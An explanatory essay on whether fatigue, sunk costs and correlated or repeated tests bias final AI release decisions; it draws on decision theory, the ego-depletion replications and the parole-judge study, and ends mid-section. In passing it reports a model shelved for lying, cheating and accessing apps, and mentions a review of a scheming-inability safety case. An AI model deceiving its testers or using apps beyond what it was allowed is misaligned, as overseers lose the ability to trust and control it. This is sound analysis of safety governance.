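# Does the final release decision suffer from coming last? Fatigue, sunk costs and escalation at AI deployment gates

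## What a final release gate is, and four ways its position could matter

A final release gate is the last point at which an AI company can approve, restrict, delay or refuse the release of a new model. By then the company has trained the model, tested it for dangerous abilities, and built and tested safeguards for it. Often its staff have also been using the model for some time.

The person or committee making the final release decision does so at the end of a long and expensive process, which may be a bad time to decide. People get tired, dislike wasting what they have spent, trust earlier checks, and feel pressure from deadlines. Whether any of this makes release decisions worse is hard to settle, partly because "last" can mean several things and the evidence for each is different.

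### From training to the release decision

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. In post-training, the company shapes the model into an assistant that behaves the way the company wants. Testing starts well before training ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its routine in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the document of test results published with a model). Anthropic saves snapshots of the model during training and tests several of them. It uses a "helpful-only" variant, which has no safeguards, to see what the model could do for someone who had got past its refusals. It bases its final risk finding on the release candidate, the version it intends to ship, and on the trend across the earlier snapshots.

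This whole series of tests and reviews is the evaluation pipeline. Capability tests, which assess how much the model could help someone do serious harm, come first in logic, if not always in time. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses automated tests, red teaming (attempts by experts to draw dangerous help out of the model), and uplift trials, which measure how much further people get with the model's help. Other tests concern the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour.

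The results rarely settle the matter by themselves. When Anthropic asked experts to score Mythos 5.1's help with weapons scenarios from 0 to 4, the biologists' median was 2. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Several scores on weapons-related tasks came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have made the model look less able than it was. Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether the model passed the lower of its two thresholds for these weapons, and treated it as if it had. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, citing weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement. Such judgements depend heavily on interpretation, which tiredness or commitment could distort.

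Developers then add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and limits on who gets access. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI estimates residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and allows a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would write separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and that both would inform the deployment decision. In practice, companies repeat the cycle of testing and adding safeguards.

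Internal use usually precedes public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. Anthropic also has a review before internal deployment, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In the company survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), some firms had completed outside safety tests before broad internal use and others only afterwards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that far less is known about how companies make these internal decisions than about public releases.

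There may soon be even earlier formal gates. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues. So the final gate is the last of several approvals, and a model can do harm before reaching it. The final gate controls the model's exposure to the outside world. Who holds that control differs between companies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight.

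The decision has more than two possible answers:

- Release, with whatever safeguards the company thinks sufficient.
- Restricted release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.
- Delay, while tests or safeguards catch up. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, the company described new safeguards as guiding the pace of development, after early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.
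- Refusal. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The launch had been due in October, as Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, recounts.

The last example shows that people can refuse a release this late, but it doesn't show how often they approve one when they shouldn't.

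### The stage-gate idea

Product developers have organised work this way for decades. Robert Cooper's Stage-Gate system, which emerged in the 1980s, divides a project into stages that gather information and gates at which named managers decide "Go" or "Kill" against set criteria. The firm commits more money only as it learns more. *Why Are Good Gate Decisions Vital?*, from *The PDMA Handbook of New Product Development*, explains that each stage often costs far more than the one before, so a firm should stop a failing project quickly. This reasoning is weakest at the final gate, when most of the development money has already been spent. An AI release gate also has a different purpose, since it exists largely to protect people outside the company. But it could share a problem that Cooper and Zhao (2026) describe in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, where teams came to treat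 getting through the gate as winning and put their effort into slide decks and rehearsed presentations at the expense of learning about the product. If something similar happened at an AI company, even a well-rested decision-maker would be relying on a file that others had prepared to win approval.

### Good decisions, bad outcomes and two kinds of error

Decision quality here means how well a decision uses the evidence available at the time, regardless of how things turn out. Late decisions are worse if they use that evidence less well.

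The decision can be wrong in two ways: a false release, which puts out an unsafe model, or a false hold, which keeps back a model that is safe enough. These names are clearer than the usual statistical terms, which can refer to opposite errors in different fields. Cooper and Zhao use "false positive" for a bad project that gets approved. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it means a harmless request that a safeguard catches by mistake, which is much closer to a false hold.

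With the evidence fixed, a company can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Restricted release makes this tradeoff less severe but doesn't remove it. To launch Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", Anthropic set its safeguards conservatively, so that queries on some topics went to a less capable model. The safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average, and some of the queries they caught were harmless. In effect, Anthropic accepted many small false holds on individual queries to avoid a false hold on the whole model.

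Suppose the evidence, properly read, implies a 2 percent chance that a model is unsafe, and that this is low enough to justify release. (Where to set the release threshold is a separate question.) Over fifty such decisions, a company should expect about one unsafe release. The decision to release that model is no worse than the other forty-nine, because the deciders had equally good evidence and used it in the same way. Conversely, a committee that approves a model without reading the test results has decided badly even if the model never hurts anyone.

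A low success rate may reflect poor gate decisions, but it isn't enough to show that they were poor. Cooper and Zhao treat it as evidence of poor decisions that only 30 percent of the projects firms approve for development succeed in the market. But a firm that earns $10 million from each success and loses $1 million on each failure makes an average of $2.3 million per project at that rate, and would be foolish to insist on better odds before approving a project.

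AI releases add a further complication because false releases are easier to detect than false holds. A false release may come to light through an accident or misuse, though perhaps only after months. A false hold leaves almost no evidence, because a model that stays inside the company can't be shown to be harmless in public use. Counting visible disasters would therefore make caution look better than it is, and a year without any would make lax decisions look fine. A better test would compare decisions on similar evidence at different positions, or give the same file to a fresh panel and see whether it reached the same verdict.

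Such a comparison could reveal two different problems. Late deciders might demand less proof of safety, which would mean more false releases and fewer false holds. Or they might read the evidence less accurately, which could increase both errors. Only the first problem is a bias towards release. A stricter standard would remedy that bias, but it would do little if deciders had stopped reading the evidence carefully.

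### Four meanings of "last"

A decision can come late in the decider's day or workload. A release meeting at six in the evening, after nine hours of other choices, is late in this sense even if the project began last month. The suspected problem is mental tiredness, which would be easy to remedy by holding the meeting in the morning and clearing the diary.

The decision can come late in a run of cases, when the same people have just judged several other models. At the current pace, this could well happen. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it repeatedly compares the new model with Mythos 5.1. A known model is a useful baseline, but any mistake about it could carry over to the next one. Still, a few cases in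 a month are far fewer than the dozens that a judge or a doctor may handle in a day.

The final release decision can come late in a chain of reviewers. Test teams report to an advisory group, which reports to executives, and outside testers contribute along the way. The last person sees what everyone before concluded, and is right to rely on those conclusions if they are sound and independent. But if each reviewer assumes that somebody else checked carefully, a release can have five approvals and only one real examination.

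Finally, the decision can come late in a project, when the company has spent a great deal, the model is nearly finished and a launch date is close. The people deciding may have championed the model from the beginning. Rest would change very little in this case, and people usually propose other remedies, such as bringing in a decider with no stake in the project or moving the launch date.

These often coincide, so it is hard to tell from any single decision which of them affected it. But they can also occur separately. A chief executive who takes up a two-year project at nine on a Monday morning is fresh, even though the decision comes very late in the project. Evidence that judges grow harsher before lunch, if it held up, would not apply to that meeting, nor would evidence about sunk costs (money and effort that no present choice can recover) apply to a tired reviewer seeing the project for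 the first time.

### The argument in four premises

The case that late gates decide badly needs all of the following:

1. Deciders arrive at the final gate in an altered state: tired, committed to the project, reassured by earlier passes or pressed for time.
2. That state moves their judgement towards release.
3. The move goes beyond what the evidence justifies.
4. Existing rules do not correct it.

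The argument needs every premise to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. To illustrate, someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, would give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance. But the first premise covers several effects, any of which could lead to the same conclusion. Tiredness might be irrelevant while commitment to the project causes all the harm, so failing to find one effect doesn't rule out the others.

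The second premise is less obvious than it sounds, because if tired people fall back on the easy or default choice, their decision depends on what the default is. Cooper and Zhao want managers at product gates to ask whether there is a good reason not to move ahead, and to let the project continue if there isn't. Under that rule, a tired committee would tend to approve the project. Under OpenAI's framework, a model whose residual risk is too high stays back until the company reduces it, so a committee too tired to work through the evidence might just as easily postpone the launch. A company's written default may also differ from what its staff feel the default is, especially when an announcement has already been drafted.

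As for the third premise, a working pipeline should have a high approval rate at the last gate. Developers will have fixed or dropped many weak models earlier, and the last decider has more evidence than anyone before. The argument holds only if the last decider approves models that a clear-headed reader of the same evidence would have refused.

The fourth premise depends on how much companies settle in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development and timelines for testing among the shared elements. Such commitments can protect a decision from the mood of the people making it. OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, which settles some doubtful cases on the side of caution before anyone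 meets to discuss the launch. Yet OpenAI describes its finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment", and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often do not state how they combine separate risks into one verdict. Both leave room for the decision-makers' state of mind to affect the outcome.

There is no known direct study of AI release committees. No known experiment has varied when a committee met, and no known dataset matches its decisions to its workload or to the money already spent. The sections below therefore test each premise with evidence from other settings, mostly from people who judged many cases quickly and alone. A release committee judges few models, usually as a group and with extensive written evidence, so how far each finding applies to it has to be argued case by case.

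## When approving a model late is the right decision

To tell whether a late approval was biased, we need to know what an unbiased decider would have done with the same evidence. Decision theory gives a benchmark based on the probability that the model is unsafe and the relative harm of approving an unsafe model versus rejecting a safe one.

### The release threshold

Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, given everything the company knows at the final gate. Let B be the cost of a false hold, in lost benefits, and H the cost of a false release, in harm done. Releasing goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pH. Holding goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Release is the better choice when

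pH < (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p < B/(B + H).

The right-hand side is the release threshold. If H is twenty times B, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If H is a hundred times B, it is about 1 percent. These figures and those in the worked example below are illustrative, since nobody knows B and H this precisely for a real model.

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, used the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Holding back a model is like treating the patient because both make sense once a problem is probable enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the equivalent rule for AI, which is to deploy a model if the odds that it is unsafe are no more than one to H/B.

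The threshold depends on whose harm the company counts, and much of H falls on people outside the company. If H is twenty times B but the company counts only half of H, it will use a threshold of 9.1 percent and release models it should hold, even if everyone making the decision is rested and impartial.

There is also a risk of counting the chance of harm twice. An unsafe model might never hurt anyone, so H has to be an average over what could happen. That average already includes the chance of harm, which shouldn't then lower p as well. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes this double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the events they want to prevent.

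### What three passes are worth

Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and each of three checks passes 95 percent of safe models and 40 percent of unsafe ones. If the checks make their errors independently, then out of 800 safe and 200 unsafe models, 760 safe and 80 unsafe ones pass the first check, 722 and 32 also pass the second, and about 686 and 13 pass all three. The chance that a model with three passes is unsafe is therefore 13 in 699, or 1.8 percent. That is well below the 4.8 percent threshold, so the company should release such a model.

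The final gate should release all 699 models. It would then have an approval rate of 100 percent and no bias, because the earlier checks had already stopped 187 of the 200 unsafe models. Drug development has a similar pattern. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47.3, 28.0 and 55.0 percent of the programmes entering each of the three phases of clinical trials got through, and 91.8 percent of those that reached regulatory review passed it. Only about 7 percent of programmes reached that review. The regulator hadn't paid to develop the drugs, so its own sunk costs can't explain the high rate.

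A high approval rate at the last gate is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bias or of careful review. A committee that approved every model without reading the files would also have a high rate.

The 1.8 percent figure depends on its inputs, including the 40 percent pass rate for unsafe models, which may be too low. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would get through a 520-prompt test with no harmful outputs 59 percent of the time. If unsafe models passed each of the three checks at that rate, a model that passed all three would have a 5.8 percent chance of being unsafe, and the company should hold it. A safety margin can allow for such mistakes, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit one when they apply their thresholds.

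### Why sunk costs cancel

Suppose the company has spent an amount S on the model. Its total expected cost is S + pH if it releases and S + (1 − p)B if it holds. S appears on both sides, so it drops out of the comparison, and the threshold is the same whether S is a million dollars or a billion. The economics paper *Mnemonomics* (2011) gives this as the standard principle for rational agents who have no limits on processing information. (Real people often do let past spending sway them, as a later section discusses.)

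Future costs affect the decision if they differ between the options. If releasing the model would add a cost c for monitoring and support, the threshold falls to (B − c)/(B + H), which is 3.6 percent when c is a quarter of B. A model with only two independent passes has a 4.2 percent chance of being unsafe, so it would be worth releasing without the added cost but not with it. A model with three passes would be worth releasing either way.

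This is also why it can make sense to finish a project that nobody should have started. Leaving safety aside, a company shouldn't spend $200 million on a model that will earn $150 million. But if it has already spent $190 million, it should finish the model, because the remaining $10 million will bring in $150 million. An outsider might still suspect that the $190 million had swayed the decision.

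Explanations for a launch often mix sunk costs with future ones. Econlib discusses a 2023 press report on why Apple wasn't waiting longer to launch its headset. Executives and analysts gave three reasons: an ideal version would take too long, competitors were already in the market, and Apple had put a lot of money into the project. The first two concern the future and could be legitimate reasons to launch, but the third is a sunk cost.

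Some economists think the standard principle is too simple. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that responding to sunk costs is often rational because of the information they carry, concerns about reputation, or limits on money and time. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) adds that sticking with a past decision can create stability. These arguments seem right, but the formula can account for them. Money spent on testing may have bought better evidence, which changes p. A company that has nearly run out of cash may lose more from a delay, which raises its B. In both cases the spending matters only through its consequences. So a decider who mentions past spending isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

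### Waiting for one more check

A company can also wait and learn more. Pauker and Kassirer use two thresholds for the probability of disease to make this choice. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the upper one, and test only in between. For an AI company, this means releasing when p is very low, holding when it is high, and running another check when it is in the middle.

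In the example, a model that has passed two checks is already below the release threshold. Releasing it then has an expected cost of 0.85B. Running the third check first, and releasing only after a pass, lowers the expected cost to 0.39B. The third check is therefore worth running if the testing and delay together cost less than 0.46B.

Further checks of the same quality are worth less and less. After three passes, a fourth check is worth 0.17B, and after four, a fifth is worth 0.04B. A sixth is worth nothing, because a check has value only if some possible result would change the decision. Even if the model failed the sixth check, the chance that it is unsafe would rise only to 3.8 percent, and the company should still release it. So a decider late in the pipeline who refuses to wait for more tests may be impatient, or the tests may have little to add.

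Waiting can also be worthwhile when something better is coming, such as a stronger safeguard. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a related choice, when firms should adopt AI. Faster expected progress can strengthen the case for waiting over immediate deployment, but what a firm learns from using a system can outweigh this. AI developers face a similar tradeoff when public use would teach them things their tests can't, although other people may be harmed in the process.

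### Checks that share a blind spot

Now suppose the three checks all look for the same signs of danger, so a model that passes one will pass them all. Three passes are then no more evidence of safety than one. Of the 840 models that pass, 80 are unsafe, or 9.5 percent. This is twice the threshold, so the company should not release the model to everyone.

As before, the file shows that the model passed three checks. A decision-maker who treats the checks as independent will estimate the risk at 1.8 percent, about a fifth of its true level, and approve the model. A well-rested person with no commitment to the project could make the same mistake. A later section covers a similar problem, which arises when reviewers copy each other's verdicts.

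The overlap can matter even if it is uncertain. If there is more than about a one in three chance that the three checks amount to only one, the chance that the model is unsafe is above 4.8 percent.

Overlap of this kind seems common in AI testing. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, a research agenda from November 2026, cites studies in which models from different providers made correlated errors, and notes that AI checkers often fail for the same reasons as the systems they check. Overlap also occurs within a single test, because developers write many prompts from the same templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test provides only about 29 percent as much information as the same number of independent prompts would.

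Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how correlation between tests changes the number needed at a release gate where a model must pass every test. In his main example, there are 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one, and each test passes 30 percent of the unacceptable candidates and 95 percent of the acceptable ones. For 99 percent of the released models to be acceptable, the gate needs 8 tests if they are independent, 74 if the correlation between the underlying scores is 0.3, and 5,182 if it is 0.5. At that point the gate also rejects more than nine in ten of the acceptable models.

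Pollanen also considers a team with 500 candidates, 10 of them acceptable, and 12 tests. If the team assumes the tests have a correlation of 0.2 but the true correlation is 0.4, it will expect 0.4 false releases when it should expect 4.3. A decider could therefore know the accuracy of every individual test and still be badly wrong about the risk. These figures are calculated from a mathematical model, so they don't show how correlated any company's tests are.

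If the chance that a model is unsafe is 9.5 percent, a restricted release might be better than a hold. Suppose that limiting access keeps half of B, the benefit of a safe model, and prevents 80 percent of the harm from an unsafe one. The expected loss is then 0.83B, compared with 0.90B for holding the model and 1.90B for full release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for cyber risk. It roughly estimates that, in June 2026, internal use was the only option that clearly kept the most advanced models below its acceptable level of harm. Access for trusted customers might also have been enough, but only if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked.

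### Retesting until a pass

Suppose instead that the company has only one check and runs it up to three times, stopping if the model passes. Nobody repairs the model between runs, and the errors on each run are independent. An unsafe model now has a 78.4 percent chance of passing eventually (1 − 0.6³), while a safe one almost always passes. If the decider learns only that the model passed, the chance that it is unsafe is 16.4 percent, only slightly lower than the initial 20 percent.

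The full record would tell the decider much more:

| What the decider knows | Chance the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Passed on the first run | 9.5% |
| Failed once, then passed | 55.8% |
| Failed twice, then passed | 93.8% |
| Passed within three runs, number unknown | 16.4% |

Drug manufacturers have long faced this problem. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes firms that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures. It calls this "testing into compliance" and rejects it as unscientific. Under the guidance, firms should set the maximum number of retests in advance and, unless they find a laboratory error, consider every result, including the failures, when deciding whether to release a batch.

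A failure needn't be final under these rules. In the guidance's example, a batch narrowly fails its first test and then passes seven retests by a wide margin, and the firm might reasonably release it after a full investigation. Release could likewise be reasonable in the worked example, where one failure followed by seven independent passes would leave only a 0.7 percent chance that the model was unsafe.

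AI developers can also get a lucky pass by testing many versions of a model. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates using the same test data. The search released a harmful candidate in 97.5 percent of trials without a correction for the number of candidates, and in 3.0 percent with it. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) reports a similar effect for "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every variant let through up to 34.5 percent of useless skills.

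Retesting after a real repair is different, because the new result concerns a changed model. Even so, Zhang and colleagues want the retest to use new data or follow a procedure for repeated testing that the developers set out beforehand. Otherwise the developers may have improved little beyond the model's performance on that particular test.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish failing to find harm from showing that a model is safe. In one simulation, they judged a harmful update on 32 categories of performance. The update was released in 99.7 percent of trials when the rule was to release it unless the data showed significant harm, and in 2.6 percent when the rule required evidence of acceptable performance in every category. An impartial committee could easily adopt the first rule by asking whether the tests had found any problems.

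### Telling bias from sound inference

To judge a release decision against this benchmark, an investigator would need several things that companies rarely publish:

- how often each check passes models already known to be safe or unsafe, and how often the checks make the same mistakes;
- every run of every check, including failures and abandoned versions;
- the deciders' own estimate of p, and the threshold they meant to use, in writing from before the launch discussion.

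The first is the hardest to get. Pollanen points out that ordinary benchmark scores can't supply it, because someone has to know independently which models are acceptable. In one demanding case, certifying a gate without relying on his model of the correlations would take about 221,000 unacceptable models. Companies can learn something from far fewer by testing models they know have a dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

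With these data, an investigator could calculate p and compare it with the deciders' estimate. If their estimate is too low, they misread the evidence. If the estimate is about right but above the threshold they had set, they lowered their standard. The fresh-panel comparison from the previous section would help detect tiredness or commitment, but it could miss overcounting, because the new panel might overcount too. A better experiment would also tell some panels which checks overlap and how many runs failed. If this information alone made them more cautious, overcounting would be a likely cause of the original approval.

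No company has made nearly enough borderline releases to judge its approvals by their outcomes. With a threshold of 4.8 percent, even the most doubtful approvals should turn out to be unsafe only about one time in twenty. It would take roughly 150 such releases to distinguish a rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent with reasonable confidence.

Outsiders may not know which documents decision-makers used. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the argument had played any part in the deployment decision or was only a research exercise.

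## Mental depletion: the theory, its failed replications and the parole judges

A tired decision-maker might misjudge the evidence even if the tests are good and they have no stake in the model. For nearly two decades, the best-known explanation was ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that earlier effort uses up. A famous study of parole judges seemed to show the same effect in real decisions. Both the theory and the study now look much weaker.

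### Self-control as a limited resource

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Roy Baumeister traces the idea to older research, where he noticed that self-control seemed to get worse with continued use. Naval sonar operators couldn't keep up their attention indefinitely, even when their lives depended on spotting an enemy submarine. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. He inferred that self-control runs on some kind of energy, and he and his colleagues published the theory in 1998.

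Self-control here covers overriding any habitual response as well as resisting impulses, so it would include a committee member making herself read an appendix when she would rather trust the summary.

In the standard test, experimenters randomly assign people to either a task that demands self-control or an easy version of it. Everyone then does a different task that also demands self-control. If the theory is right, the people who had the demanding version should do worse on the second task. The second task has to be different because the theory concerns a general resource, and people might do worse on more of the same task just because it bores them.

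In 2012, Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed another explanation, which Dang, Barker and colleagues summarise in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021). On this view, effort is unpleasant, and as the unpleasantness builds up, people become less willing to continue, though still able to, and keener to do something more rewarding. Baumeister has moved some way towards this view. He found that depleted people could still perform well if offered a good incentive, though they were even more tired afterwards, and concluded that they had been conserving energy rather than running out of it.

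The difference matters for a release committee because the importance of a decision won't help tired people who can't scrutinise a file, but it should give them a strong reason to make the effort if they are merely reluctant. They may still not see much reason to try if they believe earlier checks have already settled the matter.

### What the large replications found

Researchers usually report the size of the effect as d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* reports that a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, found a d of 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.62 means that a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67 percent of the time,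 compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

That estimate was probably much too high. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, and a small study is most likely to get a positive result when it happens to overestimate the effect. When later meta-analysts corrected for this, they couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis had helped produce the 0.62 estimate, as they note in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (2016). They then organised a new test across 23 laboratories and preregistered it, meaning that they set out the methods and analysis in advance. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports a d of 0.04, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.15, among 2,141 participants. Two laboratories found a significant effect in the expected direction, and one found a significant effect in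 the opposite direction. Scepticism among the experimenters is unlikely to explain the result, because 22 of the 23 laboratories had predicted at least a small effect, as Discover magazine reported.

Kathleen Vohs, who had criticised the choice of task in that study together with Baumeister, led the next one. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked experts on depletion to suggest tasks that would represent the theory well. They tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, using two procedures:

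- In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On a second page, half of them continued as before, while the others followed a harder rule that depended on nearby vowels. The experimenters then measured how long everyone persisted with tracing puzzles, most of which were impossible.
- In the other 16, participants spent five minutes writing about a recent trip. Half of them had to avoid words containing the letters A or N. Everyone then answered estimation questions, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

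The main analysis covered 2,461 people, after exclusions for reasons such as making too many errors on the first task or using a phone. It found an effect (d) of 0.06, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around 0.30, the size the researchers had decided in advance was reasonable to expect. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny, at 0.08.

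Of these tasks, the estimation questions most resemble a release decision, since both require a judgement from incomplete knowledge. On those questions, d was 0.01, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.12.

Dang and colleagues got a slightly more positive result. They repeated an earlier experiment that had found an effect size (d) of 0.48. Participants first did a demanding task, naming the colour of words such as "BLUE" printed in red, and then had to identify letters that appeared briefly on the opposite side of the screen from a distracting flash. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants, d was 0.10 for errors, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.19. The effect may be real, but it is about a fifth of the original size. The paper also reports a d of 0.16, but for reaction times and after removing people who might have been answering at random, an exclusion the researchers hadn't preregistered.

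### Were the participants tired enough?

Defenders of the theory reply that these experiments didn't deplete anyone very much. Junhua Dang (2016), in a commentary on the first replication, pointed out that Baumeister's original letter-crossing task was demanding because it had complicated rules, made people break a habit they had just formed, and used text that was hard to read. The replication kept only the complicated rules. Baumeister says the organisers rejected the procedures he suggested because they wanted something quick and simple, preferably run on a computer.

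Some of this criticism is fair, but it's easier to find fault with a task after seeing the result. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned the task if the study had found an effect.

Vohs and colleagues' study also meets part of the objection. Their letter-crossing task did make participants form a habit and then break it. Across the two procedures, people rated the demanding version at 4.5 out of 7 for effort and difficulty, and the easy version at 2.6. The ban on A and N increased perceived effort much more than the letter-crossing rule did, yet the performance effect after it was, if anything, smaller. (The second tasks were different too, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

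Still, participants were only slightly more tired after the demanding version (3.3 out of 7, compared with 2.9). In an exploratory analysis, the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams (2021) argued in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the study left the question open.

If every null result is taken to mean that the participants weren't depleted enough, no experiment can count against the theory. Its defenders need to specify how much effort is enough and then test that. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Ego Depletion* by lengthening the first task to 30–40 minutes of demanding attention work, then giving participants a second task in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 participants, they found effects of 0.31 to 0.35, with almost no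 variation between samples beyond that expected by chance.

This is the best evidence that depletion of some kind exists. Baumeister thinks it should settle the case. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, also finds the result convincing, but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for more than a century. He argues that the original theory held that a few minutes of self-control could be enough, and that the new result doesn't support the many studies that relied on this. He seems right, because an effect after a longer task doesn't show that the short tasks had one, or that a resource ran out. Baumeister now calls ego depletion "a kind of fatigue", so the two are closer than their titles suggest.

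*Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025), however, found no evidence of depletion. The researchers combined a visual task with a more demanding one and had expected performance to get steadily worse.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 rested reviewers would notice a certain flaw in a test report before a release decision. If fatigue lowered their performance by a third of a standard deviation, about 83 would notice it; if by 0.06 standard deviations, about 89 would. The larger effect would be worth preventing, especially since a break takes little time. But *Revisiting Ego Depletion* measured rapid responses soon after a long, monotonous task. It didn't test whether people become worse at weighing written evidence, or whether discussion with colleagues would make up for any decline.

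### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges over 50 days. Most cases were requests for parole, and the rest were mainly requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker as advisers. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two food breaks, which divided the day into three sessions.

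The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end. After the break, the rate returned to about 65 percent. All eight judges were more likely to rule for the prisoner early in a session than late. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments, and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. It also remained when they controlled for the share of requests the judge had already granted that day, in case judges were working to a quota.

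Danziger and colleagues argued that the order of cases was close to arbitrary. It depended mostly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers couldn't see how earlier cases had gone. The judge chose when to take a break but didn't know the details of the next case.

The link to depletion is less direct, and Danziger and colleagues offered it only as speculation. They suggested that refusing was the easier choice because it kept the prisoner's situation as it was. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable rulings 7.4, and the written verdicts for refusals were about half as long. The number of cases heard also predicted rulings better than the minutes worked, which hinted that making decisions tired the judges more than the passing of time did, although the two measures were closely related. But nobody measured how tired the judges were. A break with food might have helped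 through rest, mood or blood sugar, and the data can't separate these.

### Case order and the clock

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon challenged the claim that case order was random. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that it wasn't. Prisoners without lawyers usually went last in each session, and they were less likely to get parole. Judges also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. The approval rate could therefore have fallen because of which prisoners came last, even if the judges stayed just as alert.

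Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't report whether the decline was as steep with that control as without it. He also notes that statistical controls can't fully remove the influence of something measured only roughly, such as the severity of a crime.

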